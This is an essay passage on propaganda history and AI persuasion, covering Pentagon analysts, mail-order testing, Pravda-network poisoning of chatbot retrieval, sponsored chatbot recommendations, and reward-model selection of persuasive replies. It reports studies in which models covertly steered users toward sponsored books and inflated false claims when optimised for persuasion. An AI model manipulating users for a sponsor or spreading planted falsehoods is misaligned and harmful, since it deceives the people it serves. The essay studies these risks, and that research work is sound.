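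The Pentagon's inspector general cleared the programme in January 2009 but withdrew the report as flawed that May, according to Free Government Information. GAO's *Department of Defense--Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009) then concluded that the programme had not broken a ban on unauthorised government propaganda, which covers material that conceals its official source. GAO's reasons, quoted in The Washington Times (2011), were that it had found no evidence that the department had tried to hide its outreach from the public or had paid for positive commentary. The opinion did not consider whether the officers had told viewers about their business ties.

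Because GAO had already answered the propaganda question, the DoD Inspector General did not reopen it in a second report in November 2011. The investigators found that the programme complied with policy. They confirmed that Rumsfeld's staff had frequently supplied talking points before broadcasts, according to *Pentagon Finds No Fault in Ties to TV Analysts*. They found no financial benefit to the analysts from the programme, but The Washington Times notes that they based this on interviews.

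These findings are compatible with Barstow's. The Pentagon did not keep the programme itself secret, so GAO could find no concealment. But a viewer watching General Shepperd needed to know that the Pentagon had flown him to Cuba and briefed him on the way, and the instruction not to discuss such contacts made viewers less likely to find out.

### Do people take a chatbot's advice?

A chatbot can hold a similar position if people ask it for advice and act on the answer. In a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults, about 57 per cent of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and about as many said they had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which cites the survey, warns that these answers depend on people's memory of all their chatbot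 use. Someone who made one purchase on a chatbot's advice is counted the same as someone who asks for advice every day, and neither can be sure what they would have bought otherwise.

*Straight to the Product* (2026) measured what people did after an assistant named a specific product. About 2 in 100 such answers led to a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02 in 100 during an earlier week. Searches for the product's name rose about 24-fold. Some of these people were already shopping for such a product, and a page visit doesn't always lead to a purchase. Even so, a sponsor who could choose which product the assistant named would gain a good deal, especially if many people asked.

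### Planting material for chatbots to find

Material that a sponsor plants on the web can reach a chatbot's users through training or retrieval. In training, false claims repeated on enough web pages might influence what the model writes later. Researchers call attempts to influence models this way "LLM grooming". In retrieval, the system searches the web when a user asks a question and adds some of the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. A page can therefore affect answers within hours of being published.

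The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the development of a multilingual model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The model's developers believe the network mainly targets AI training data, since it seems to make little effort to attract human readers, so they excluded its sites from their own training data. This may protect the model's training, but the same articles could still reach the model if an operator later connected it to a search engine.

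NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, has regularly tested chatbots on false claims from such sources. In March 2025, it reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. Anthropic's Claude usually did best in its tests. However, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude's performance had worsened in an audit in late April 2026.

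NewsGuard gave the free version of Claude ten false claims from Russian sources and ten from Iranian state media or other pro-Iranian sources. It tested each claim with three prompts: an "innocent" one that asked whether the claim was true, a "leading" one that assumed it was and asked for details, and a "malign" one that asked for help spreading it. NewsGuard counts the first two as typical use.

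| Source of the false claims | Type of prompt | Answers that repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | Typical | 3 of 20 |
| Russian | Malign | 2 of 10 |
| Iranian | Typical | 4 of 20 |
| Iranian | Malign | 0 of 10 |

One of the claims was that Human Rights Watch had reported that 450 Ukrainian men were dying every month trying to cross the river Tisza to avoid military service. A Russian operation that impersonates credible organisations had invented the claim, and 11 Pravda sites had spread it. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all of the country's borders since February 2022. Claude confirmed the claim in response to a leading prompt and cited a Slovak site in the Pravda network. It also linked to a 2024 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which did not support the claim because it gave a total of only 45 deaths.

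Claude failed on 15 per cent of typical prompts about Russian claims, and every failure cited Russian state-affiliated media. Marchl and colleagues contrast this with seven earlier audits, in which Claude cited such sources in 4 per cent of answers. The sample is too small to establish how much changed, because three failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 38 per cent. Of the four failures on Iranian claims, two concerned the same story, about Chinese oil deals in yuan. The prompts used claims that NewsGuard already knew to be false, so the figures do not measure how often Claude misleads people who ask ordinary questions.

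Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that planted material has had much effect. In April 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin claims in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only 4 of those 34 used the site to support the claim. Most of the others treated the claim with caution, though about a third presented the site as one side of a set of "conflicting reports".

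Almost all of the Pravda citations came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of subjects. They blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds so few reliable pages that the chatbot uses whatever is there. They also criticise NewsGuard's 2025 report for withholding its full set of prompts and for counting some answers in which a chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

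Their results are good evidence that Russian propaganda has not spread through chatbots' answers generally, but they are less reassuring about newly invented stories. When someone makes up a Human Rights Watch report, no reliable outlet has written about it. The fabrication therefore creates its own data void, which lasts until someone publishes a correction that the search can find. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but think the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material too indiscriminately to be doing so. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, considers their findings compatible with NewsGuard's.

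Both studies are better evidence about retrieval than about training. Claude's citations show which pages it drew on while answering, and neither study tested whether the network's articles had changed what a model had learned. Retrieval can also favour the network's articles by accident. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, suggested to NewsGuard that news reports exposing the Pravda sites may have raised them in search rankings by linking to them.

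### Paid recommendations

A sponsor can also pay the company that runs the chatbot. Google began showing advertisements with its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI's trial reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. AI companies had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

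An operator can show an advertisement in a separate box beside the model's answer, or instruct the model to recommend the sponsor's product in the answer itself. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared both kinds of approach in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books that came up were "sponsored", so a person who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

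The table shows the percentage of people who chose a sponsored book and a score for how well people detected the promotion. The score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose one (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First in search results | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| First in the chatbot's list, in neutral words | 26.8 | 3.6 |
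| The chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| The chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Putting a book first made little difference in either format, so the instruction to persuade, rather than the conversation itself, swayed people. When the chatbot followed that instruction openly, 22 per cent of people reported noticing bias, and those who did could usually say which books it had favoured.

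The labels reduced the sponsor's success by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. But the groups were too small to rule out a reduction of about 12 points, and Salvi and colleagues recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one. They suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the arguments in the chat. People could learn from the label that a book had a sponsor, but not that the chatbot was describing the other books less favourably for that reason.

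That treatment of the other books seems to have mattered most. Sponsored books won more often in conversations where the chatbot added warnings about their rivals or described them flatly. The models praised almost every sponsored book, so the experiment could not show how much praise contributed. Outright false claims were rare, so much of the persuasion seems to have worked by raising doubts about the alternatives without saying anything a fact-checker could call false. These findings are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics, and something about some conversations may have led to both the warnings and the choice of the sponsored book.

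To test whether people wanted the book they had chosen, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The chatbots changed which book people chose without making them more willing to give up a dollar for it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion and hardly changed in the group that had used the search page.

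The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched a request, so on average they were no worse than the others. Real sponsors may pay to promote something more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently favoured it. Of the customer defences it tested, the most effective was a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words). This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The title suggests asking for a table, which lets a customer compare prices side by side. But people have to think of asking, and most of the book buyers had not noticed that anything was wrong.

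### What the adviser knows

Boddewyn knew who was paying him and General Shepperd knew who had flown him to Guantánamo, so either man could have told his audience. If asked directly, he would have had to reveal the connection, refuse to answer or lie.

A chatbot with a sponsor's instructions is in a roughly similar position. Whatever a model can be said to know, the instruction to favour certain books was part of its input throughout the conversation and could affect every recommendation. The models in the experiment also adjusted their tactics when told to hide what they were doing. The instruction is also a written record, like the tobacco companies' memoranda that the government's lawyers used and the Pentagon emails that the *New York Times* obtained. A court or an auditor could demand it from the operator.

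When Claude confirmed the story about the Tisza, the prompt contained the false claim and its search returned a page that looked like Slovak news. NewsGuard reported no instruction to favour Russia, and asking the model who was paying for its answer would have revealed nothing. Claude was more like the newspaper editors who reprinted the corpse factory story than a paid expert. Its answer included a link, but a user who followed it would have found an article that appeared to confirm the claim.

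The remedies therefore differ. An operator can delete a sponsor's instruction in a minute. A provider that wants to keep out planted pages has to keep identifying the sites as new ones appear, and the Pravda network alone had nearly 300. The provider may also know something that the model cannot detect. NewsGuard sent Anthropic questions about these citations on 30 April 2026. By 4 May, the company had asked about the method but had not answered the questions.

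## Choosing messages by their effect

The chatbots that promoted sponsored books chose their own tactics but got no feedback on which ones worked. Persuaders who measure the response can improve on their first attempt. Suppose country A prints four leaflets for the dockworkers, each with a coupon for a free booklet that is mailed to a different box number. One leaflet says that the cranes are old, one that three men have died, one that the port's director has bought a yacht, and one that the insurer has stopped paying widows. A's agents hand out each leaflet at a similar set of docks and count the coupons returned. If the leaflet about widows brings in the most, they drop the others, write four new versions of it and count again.

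The story about the widows is false, but counting coupons cannot reveal that. The method needs only several versions of a message, comparable audiences and a response that someone can count. The count can help an official find his most effective lie, but it can also lead an official who does not know the story is false to spread it without deciding to lie.

### Mail-order advertising

American mail-order advertisers used this method routinely by the early 1920s. Each advertisement carried a key, usually on a coupon, that showed which advertisement had prompted a reply. In *Scientific Advertising*, the copywriter Claude Hopkins (1923) described an advertisement for a five-dollar article that brought in replies at 85 cents each. A second writer submitted a version he thought was better, but its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's version cut the cost to 41 cents and ran for two years.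 At 250,000 replies a year, it saved $110,000 a year compared with the first advertisement.

Hopkins considered measurement necessary because advertisers' judgement, he wrote, often failed nine times in ten. He had records for nearly 2,000 headlines for one product, all used with almost identical text, and a new headline commonly multiplied the replies by five or ten. Advertisers also used the results to choose what to tell people about a product. A toothpaste might both prevent decay and beautify the teeth, but tests showed that warnings about decay attracted few buyers, so the most successful toothpaste advertiser kept them out of its headlines. Readers first saw the claims that sold toothpaste, which were not necessarily the most important for their teeth.

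Hopkins judged an advertisement by its cost per customer or per dollar of sales, because it could attract many worthless replies. Mail-order firms sent out nearly all their goods subject to return, so a customer could send back a vacuum cleaner that did not work as promised. A firm that counted completed sales therefore had some reason to be accurate, though only about things customers could discover at home.

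Beer drinkers could discover much less. Brewers had spent millions of dollars calling their beer "pure", with little effect. Then one brewer described how he cooled his beer in filtered air, washed every bottle four times and had run 1,018 experiments to develop his yeast. According to Hopkins, this was the greatest success in the history of beer advertising, although any brewer could have made the same claims. Each statement may have been true, but a drinker could easily conclude that this beer was purer than its rivals. Hopkins concluded that people discount phrases such as "best in the world" but accept precise figures, because they do not expect advertisers to lie about them.

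He was also promoting his own trade, and he seldom named the companies in his examples. His figures are better evidence of how the method worked than of how much it achieved.

### The army's film experiments

Hopkins mostly compared one advertisement with another, which can show which works better but not whether either has much effect. During the Second World War, the US Army tested its training films against no film at all. Carl Hovland, working with Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, showed films from the *Why We Fight* series to some units and not to others, then gave both groups the same questionnaire. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) reports the results.

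The films taught soldiers a good deal about events such as the Battle of Britain and changed some of their opinions about those events. The army had made the films mainly to increase soldiers' willingness to fight, but they had little or no effect on it. Without a control group, the army could have assumed that soldiers who had learned from the films were also more motivated.

In another experiment, the researchers tested two versions of a radio talk arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One gave only the arguments for this view, while the other also mentioned the arguments against it. The two were about equally persuasive overall, but the two-sided version worked better on men who had started out disagreeing, and the one-sided version worked better on men who already agreed. A persuader who followed these results would mention the other side to sceptics and leave it out for supporters,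 choosing how candid to be by the effect on each audience, as Hopkins chose headlines by their effect.

### Opinion testing for Kuwait

The Wirthlin Group, which had been the Reagan administration's pollster, did research for Hill and Knowlton's 1990 campaign for Kuwait. It reported receiving $1.1 million for the work, according to Stauber and Rampton's *How the public relations industry sold the Gulf War to the US*. The group ran daily opinion polls to find the themes and slogans that would build support for military action. It also used audience surveys to adjust the Kuwaiti ambassador's clothes and hairstyle so that television viewers would like him more.

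Dee Alsop, a Wirthlin executive, later said in a Canadian documentary that his job was "to identify the messages that really resonate emotionally with the American people". The strongest theme was that Saddam Hussein was a madman who had committed atrocities against his own people and could do more harm. Much of that was true, since his forces had killed Kurdish civilians with poison gas.

Testing may also have selected the false story about the incubators, but this is less certain. MERIP reports that the firm monitored how focus groups reacted to various horror stories and "apparently" concluded that this one would be the most effective. Alsop's quoted remarks do not mention the story, and Stauber and Rampton, who are critics of the public relations industry, do not say that Wirthlin tested it. If MERIP is right, the focus groups could show how strongly the story affected people but not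 whether it was true.

### The method as an algorithm

A large language model can write the variants, and a reward model can take the audience's place. Each time the person sends a message, the operator's software does three things:

1. It gives the model the conversation so far, x, and collects k different replies, y₁ to yₖ.
2. It gives each reply to the reward model, R, which predicts how far that reply would move the person's opinion.
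3. It sends the reply with the highest score and discards the others.

In symbols, the person receives

y* = argmax R(x, yᵢ),

where "argmax" means the reply for which R is largest.

Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model of this kind by training a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which other people had reported their opinions before and after. They generated 12 candidate replies per turn in one experiment and 20 in another. With 12 candidates, a seven-turn conversation would involve 84 replies, of which the person would see seven.

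Hopkins had to publish an advertisement and wait for readers to send in the coupons. The reward model also depends on measurements of real people, but once trained on them, it can compare 12 replies to a person's latest message before that person sees any of them. Hopkins or his client read each advertisement before paying to print it, but nobody reads the chosen reply before it goes out unless the operator adds a review step.

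The formula contains no term for truth. R predicts a change in opinion, so a false claim lowers a reply's score only if it is the kind of claim that makes people harder to persuade. A plausible falsehood costs nothing. An operator could change this by subtracting a penalty:

y* = argmax [R(x, yᵢ) − λF(x, yᵢ)].

F is the estimated number of false claims in the reply, and λ is how many points of opinion change the operator would give up to avoid one false claim. The table compares three possible replies to a dockworker, using scores invented for illustration. In each of the last three columns, the reply with the highest total is chosen.

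| Reply | R | F | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three deaths and the cranes' true age | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The same, plus an invented warning from an engineer | 5.2 | 1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| The same, plus an invented widow and an invented sum of money | 6.0 | 3 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

Without a penalty, the software sends the reply with three false claims. With a small penalty, it sends the reply with one false claim, and with a larger penalty, it sends the accurate reply.

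The penalty is only as accurate as the estimate of F. If the fact-checking software misses some false claims, the formula will favour the replies that contain them, because the penalty doesn't reduce their high scores. It also doesn't penalise replies that mislead by omission, so one that correctly reports the three deaths but leaves out the twenty years without a fatal accident has an F of zero. The software can only choose among replies that the model has written, so if all 12 contain a false claim, the dockworker will receive a false claim unless the software can reject the whole batch.

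### What made AI models persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this method alongside several others. They recruited 76,977 participants through a paid survey platform. Between December 2024 and May 2025, most of them talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. A month after people had talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

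The table compares the main ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
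| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

The reward model helped commercial systems less, possibly because their 12 or 20 candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. But it raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator can run a model of that size on a laptop without the provider's permission or knowledge.

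More computing made the open-source models more persuasive when they all had the same post-training. Among commercial models, differences in post-training mattered more than computing. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing.

The gain from personalisation never exceeded one point in the experiments, even when the model was given a person's age, politics and stated reasons for their view. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica's claims about targeting voters had suggested a larger effect.

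The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims the model made. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. Hopkins had come to a similar view about his beer advertisement, but he had to find his facts first, and he wrote of reading for weeks to find a single useful one. A model can produce a precise claim even if it has found no fact to support it.

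### More claims and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model, with access to web search, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, which came to 81 per cent of the total. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

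Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model reduced the open-source models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

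More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among the open-source models with the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points and left their persuasiveness about the same. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy therefore depends on how an operator makes the model more persuasive.

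Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the most effective methods. The estimated effect averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and reached 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained many more false claims.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
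| Share that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Accurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 4.7 | 15.8 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the averages. An earlier preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reported 22.1 claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, 29.7 per cent of them false, which works out to about 6.6 false claims per conversation.

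The larger number of claims explains only part of the increase in false claims. If the error rate had stayed at 16 per cent, 22.5 claims would have included about 3.6 false ones. The other three or so came from the higher error rate. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of facts it has good grounds for, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

A person in one of these conversations also heard more than three times as many accurate claims as usual. They could come away better informed on several points and wrong on six or seven others, and could not easily tell which were which. Delmer's listeners were in a similar position, except that his staff had planted the falsehoods on purpose.

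### Ordering a model to fabricate

To test whether false claims persuade people better than true ones, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a large open-source model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, but it did not make the model more persuasive. The estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

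A second analysis supported the same conclusion. Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Falsehood therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason they persuade.

The test was fairly weak, however, because the order to fabricate hardly changed the model's behaviour. It added only 2.5 points to the error rate, perhaps because the model mostly did not follow it or because the ordinary instruction already produced so many errors. The result cannot show what would happen if a model invented most of its evidence. It also concerns political opinions on which people had already heard arguments. A claim about something the audience knows nothing about, such as the incubators in an occupied hospital, might work differently.

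Making up evidence may have helped Wei and colleagues' Old Bailey prosecutor more than it helps a model arguing about housing or taxation, which has far more true material to draw on. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and once it had used that list, it could add new evidence only by inventing it.

### Competing for simulated audiences

Selecting the best of several replies doesn't change the model that wrote them. An operator can also train the model on the selected replies so that its later ones resemble them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of this training when models compete for customers, voters and social media followers. They took the name from an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

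El and Zou used two small open-source models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, told it to stay truthful, and had it write two competing messages. A third model, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between the messages and explained its choices. They then trained the writing model on the message that most of the 20 people preferred. In a second version of the training, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's explanations.

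The table shows the results of the second version. The gain is how far above 50 per cent the trained model scored in direct competition with the same model before training. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that another AI model judged to be misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False before (%) | False after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
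| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Election messages | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Election messages | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media posts | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Falsehood increased in five of the six rows, but most of the changes were small. The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. That increase was consistent each time El and Zou repeated the check, but the 14 per cent increase in Llama's deceptive sales pitches was not. It amounted to about three pitches in a thousand, and two of the trained model's three scores were identical to the untrained model's two highest. The exception to the overall increase was Llama's social media posts, which became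 more accurate as they became more popular.

The abstract also pairs figures from different models or training methods. It sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside that 14 per cent increase in deception, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience that had ages, incomes and education levels but no life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections increased again, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. The kinds of falsehood that training encouraged therefore depended partly on the simulated audience.

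Real people also preferred the product descriptions Llama wrote after training, choosing them over its earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This shows that success with a simulated audience can carry over to people, but not that the false claims were responsible, since most of the new descriptions contained none. El and Zou point out that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish a seller for inventing things, so training on their reactions might discourage some false claims.

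One of their examples follows Hopkins's advice about precise claims. Before training, a model wrote an advertisement for a Garmin watch case that left out what the case was made of. After the first version of the training, its advertisement praised the case's "high-quality materials". After the second, it described soft and flexible silicone, although silicone did not appear in the product description. The case may have been silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim.

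The source of the examples may explain why Hackenburg and colleagues' imitation training, unlike El and Zou's, improved accuracy. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive conversations came from GPT-4o, so smaller models were learning from a stronger one. El and Zou's models learned from their own winning messages, including any invented claims that had helped them win. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, which learned from ratings of its own replies, also became more willing to make unsupported claims.

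### Falsehood that nobody ordered

Jones and Bergen distinguish strategic deception from incidental falsehood by whether the behaviour responds to incentives. A system deceives strategically if it can give true answers when it has reason to, but gives misleading ones when rewards or instructions favour them. They draw this distinction because a system that misleads only when given an incentive poses different risks from one that makes random mistakes.

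The prosecutor in the Old Bailey cases fits the first description fairly well, because its training rewarded invention whenever the juror believed it. GPT-4o is harder to place. Telling it to provide facts led it to make more false claims, but the instruction asked for evidence, and the false claims apparently did not help. They count as deception by their effect, but the experiment gives no reason to think that anyone intended to deceive.

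If lies are what persuades people, an operator has to choose between honesty and success, but if they are a by-product, an honest operator loses little persuasive effect. If the 0.3-point gain for each additional claim held for every claim, true or false, removing all 6.8 false claims from a conversation would reduce its 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, and any λ above 0.3 would make a false claim not worth including. The operator's failure to check is therefore harder to excuse if the lies are a by-product.

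An operator can estimate how often its system makes false claims by checking a sample of conversations, even if it could not have known that a particular reply was false. At 6.8 false claims per conversation, 10,000 conversations will contain about 68,000. An operator that tests every reply for persuasiveness and none for accuracy has chosen not to find this out, and someone there can be held responsible for the choice of what to measure.

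The provider bears some responsibility. OpenAI's post-training produced the less accurate version of GPT-4o, and the experiment's participants had no say in that. Providers can also refuse training jobs. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the job because the material concerned elections. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media. A provider that releases a model for anyone to download cannot enforce such a refusal afterwards, so only the operator can check what the model tells people.

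El and Zou doubt that operators will do this voluntarily, because most of the harm from false claims falls on the public and a company answers for them only if a court finds it liable. A company that expects to pay for each false claim has a reason to add the missing penalty to its formula, and it could use the size of the expected payment to set λ roughly.

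## The people who carry it out, refuse or reveal it

An official who has chosen a message still needs people to write, translate and deliver it. In the world wars, a large campaign needed thousands of them. Any of them could refuse the work or tell an outsider about it, so the secret organisations carefully controlled what each person knew.

### How many people it took

George Creel told a meeting of newspaper editors in January 1918 that the Committee on Public Information had only 215 paid employees, who directed 5,000 volunteer writers and artists and 20,000 public speakers (quoted in Brown, 2014). The best-known volunteers were the Four Minute Men, who gave short patriotic talks, mostly in cinemas. An apparently later description, *Committee on Public Information*, lists 35,000 of them and another 10,000 speakers in a separate division. By the end there were 75,000 Four Minute Men, who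 gave 755,190 speeches in 5,200 communities, according to the committee's own final report.

According to HistoryNet, the programme cost the government $101,555.10, or about 13 cents a speech. Creel claimed a total audience of 314,454,514. The United States had little more than 100 million people, so he must have counted many of them several times.

The speeches cost little because the speakers were unpaid, supported the war and did not have to hide whom they spoke for. A government that can recruit 75,000 people for a cause it states openly could not use that many to circulate a forgery, because one indignant volunteer could expose it.

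The size of the Political Warfare Executive is harder to establish. Hansard's *Written Answers* (1943) lists the staff of Britain's new wartime departments, including 2,805 people at the Ministry of Information, but omits the executive. In November 1945, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said that the Political Intelligence Department, the executive's cover name, employed 963 people at home, 1,777 abroad and about 280 part-time, according to Hansard's *Political Intelligence Department* (1945). Germany had surrendered six months earlier, so these figures don't reliably show how many people had worked on forgeries and fake radio stations.

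The fake stations needed few people, but neither side could find many suitable ones in wartime. Delmer's speakers had to pass for Germans. In Berlin, the German propaganda ministry used about two dozen British citizens to write and present programmes for five stations that posed as British. The speakers on these stations knew that they were not where they claimed to be.

### What each group was allowed to know

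In 1939, the propaganda department at Woburn Abbey, north of London, forbade its staff to give anyone their address or describe their work. It sent their letters to London for posting, according to Bedford Borough Council's *Woburn Secret Operations*. The Political Warfare Executive, which took over in 1941, borrowed the name of a real Foreign Office department. Smith's *The Political Warfare Executive* (2018) quotes a secret note that routed all outside correspondence through that department's address in Berkeley Square.

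The cover lasted for decades. In her 1992 autobiography, the novelist Muriel Spark, who had worked for Delmer, still gave the Political Intelligence Department as her employer and wrongly described it as part of the intelligence service MI6. Churchill had announced the executive's existence to Parliament in September 1941, but he ruled out questions on secret matters.

Secrecy also applied inside the Political Warfare Executive. Regional sections at Woburn handled intelligence and operations, while the central departments worked mainly in London, according to The National Archives' *Political Warfare Executive and Foreign Office, Political Intelligence Department*. Woodward and Smith found in *A sort of secret, hidden propaganda of a cultural kind* that many employees had only the vaguest idea of what the executive did. Some of the writers it recruited apparently believed they were working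 for the Foreign Office or the BBC.

The novelist Graham Greene briefly ran the section that produced *Choix*, a literary magazine for France. He put a poem by Paul Éluard on its first page, over his chief's objections, and later insisted that the poem was "not propaganda". According to a 1943 guide to the executive's French periodicals, an earlier magazine should have "a definite propaganda slant", like everything else the executive prepared. Woodward and Smith consider Greene's remark either naive or disingenuous. But *Choix* was white propaganda, and nobody needed him to lie. He could choose poems he admired while his managers paid for them to increase British influence in France.

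These divisions were mainly for security, since a translator who has seen only one leaflet cannot give away the date of a landing. They also meant that few people had to decide whether to take part in a deception.

The divisions also caused problems. Streatfield blames the executive's distance from London for delays and quarrels. He attributes most of the early disorder to several departments duplicating each other's work. The executive also depended on people outside its control. Aircrews dropped leaflets written for Bavarian Catholics on the Ruhr, at the other end of Germany, and dropped others into the North Sea, partly because pilots wanted to get rid of them as soon as possible.

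### Why people went along

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards take part in harm without condemning themselves, a process he called moral disengagement. People may give the act a harmless name, believe that a good cause justifies it, treat it as someone else's decision, or share it among so many that nobody feels responsible.

In an experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, students punished other people's mistakes with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when they thought the machine would average their choice with those of two other students. The experiment tested cruelty rather than lying, but responsibility for the Political Warfare Executive's rumours was divided in a similar way. One person invented the rumour, a committee approved it and an agent in Lisbon repeated it. The inventor could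 leave the decision to the committee, and the agent could say he was only passing on what London had sent.

Using outside contractors further separated the people involved in a deception. Soldiers wrote the articles for Iraqi newspapers, while the Lincoln Group's staff dealt with the editors and misled them. The client can also say that the contractor chose the methods, and the contractor can say that it was serving a client.

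Harmless names for deception were common. The CIA appeared as "Sponsor" in its agreement with Radio Free Europe's committee, and the tobacco companies had "special projects". But Delmer called his harmful items "dirt", and Spark wrote without embarrassment of "the successful and purposeful deceit of the enemy". People who thought it right to deceive Nazi Germany had little need for euphemism. Bandura's theory also covers them, because he counts moral justification as a form of disengagement. The theory explains how people become comfortable with what they do, but it does not establish whether their reasons are good.

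The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that a liar needs a clear idea of the truth he is hiding, and that American officials had lost track of it and ended up deceiving themselves about the Vietnam War. Her essay "Lying in Politics" (1971) is about the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American policy in Vietnam that Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, gave to the press. Arendt blamed officials who had learned from public relations to care mainly about America's image, and "problem-solvers" who trusted their theories more than the facts. Intelligence analysts had often reported accurately, but their reports had little influence on decision-makers.

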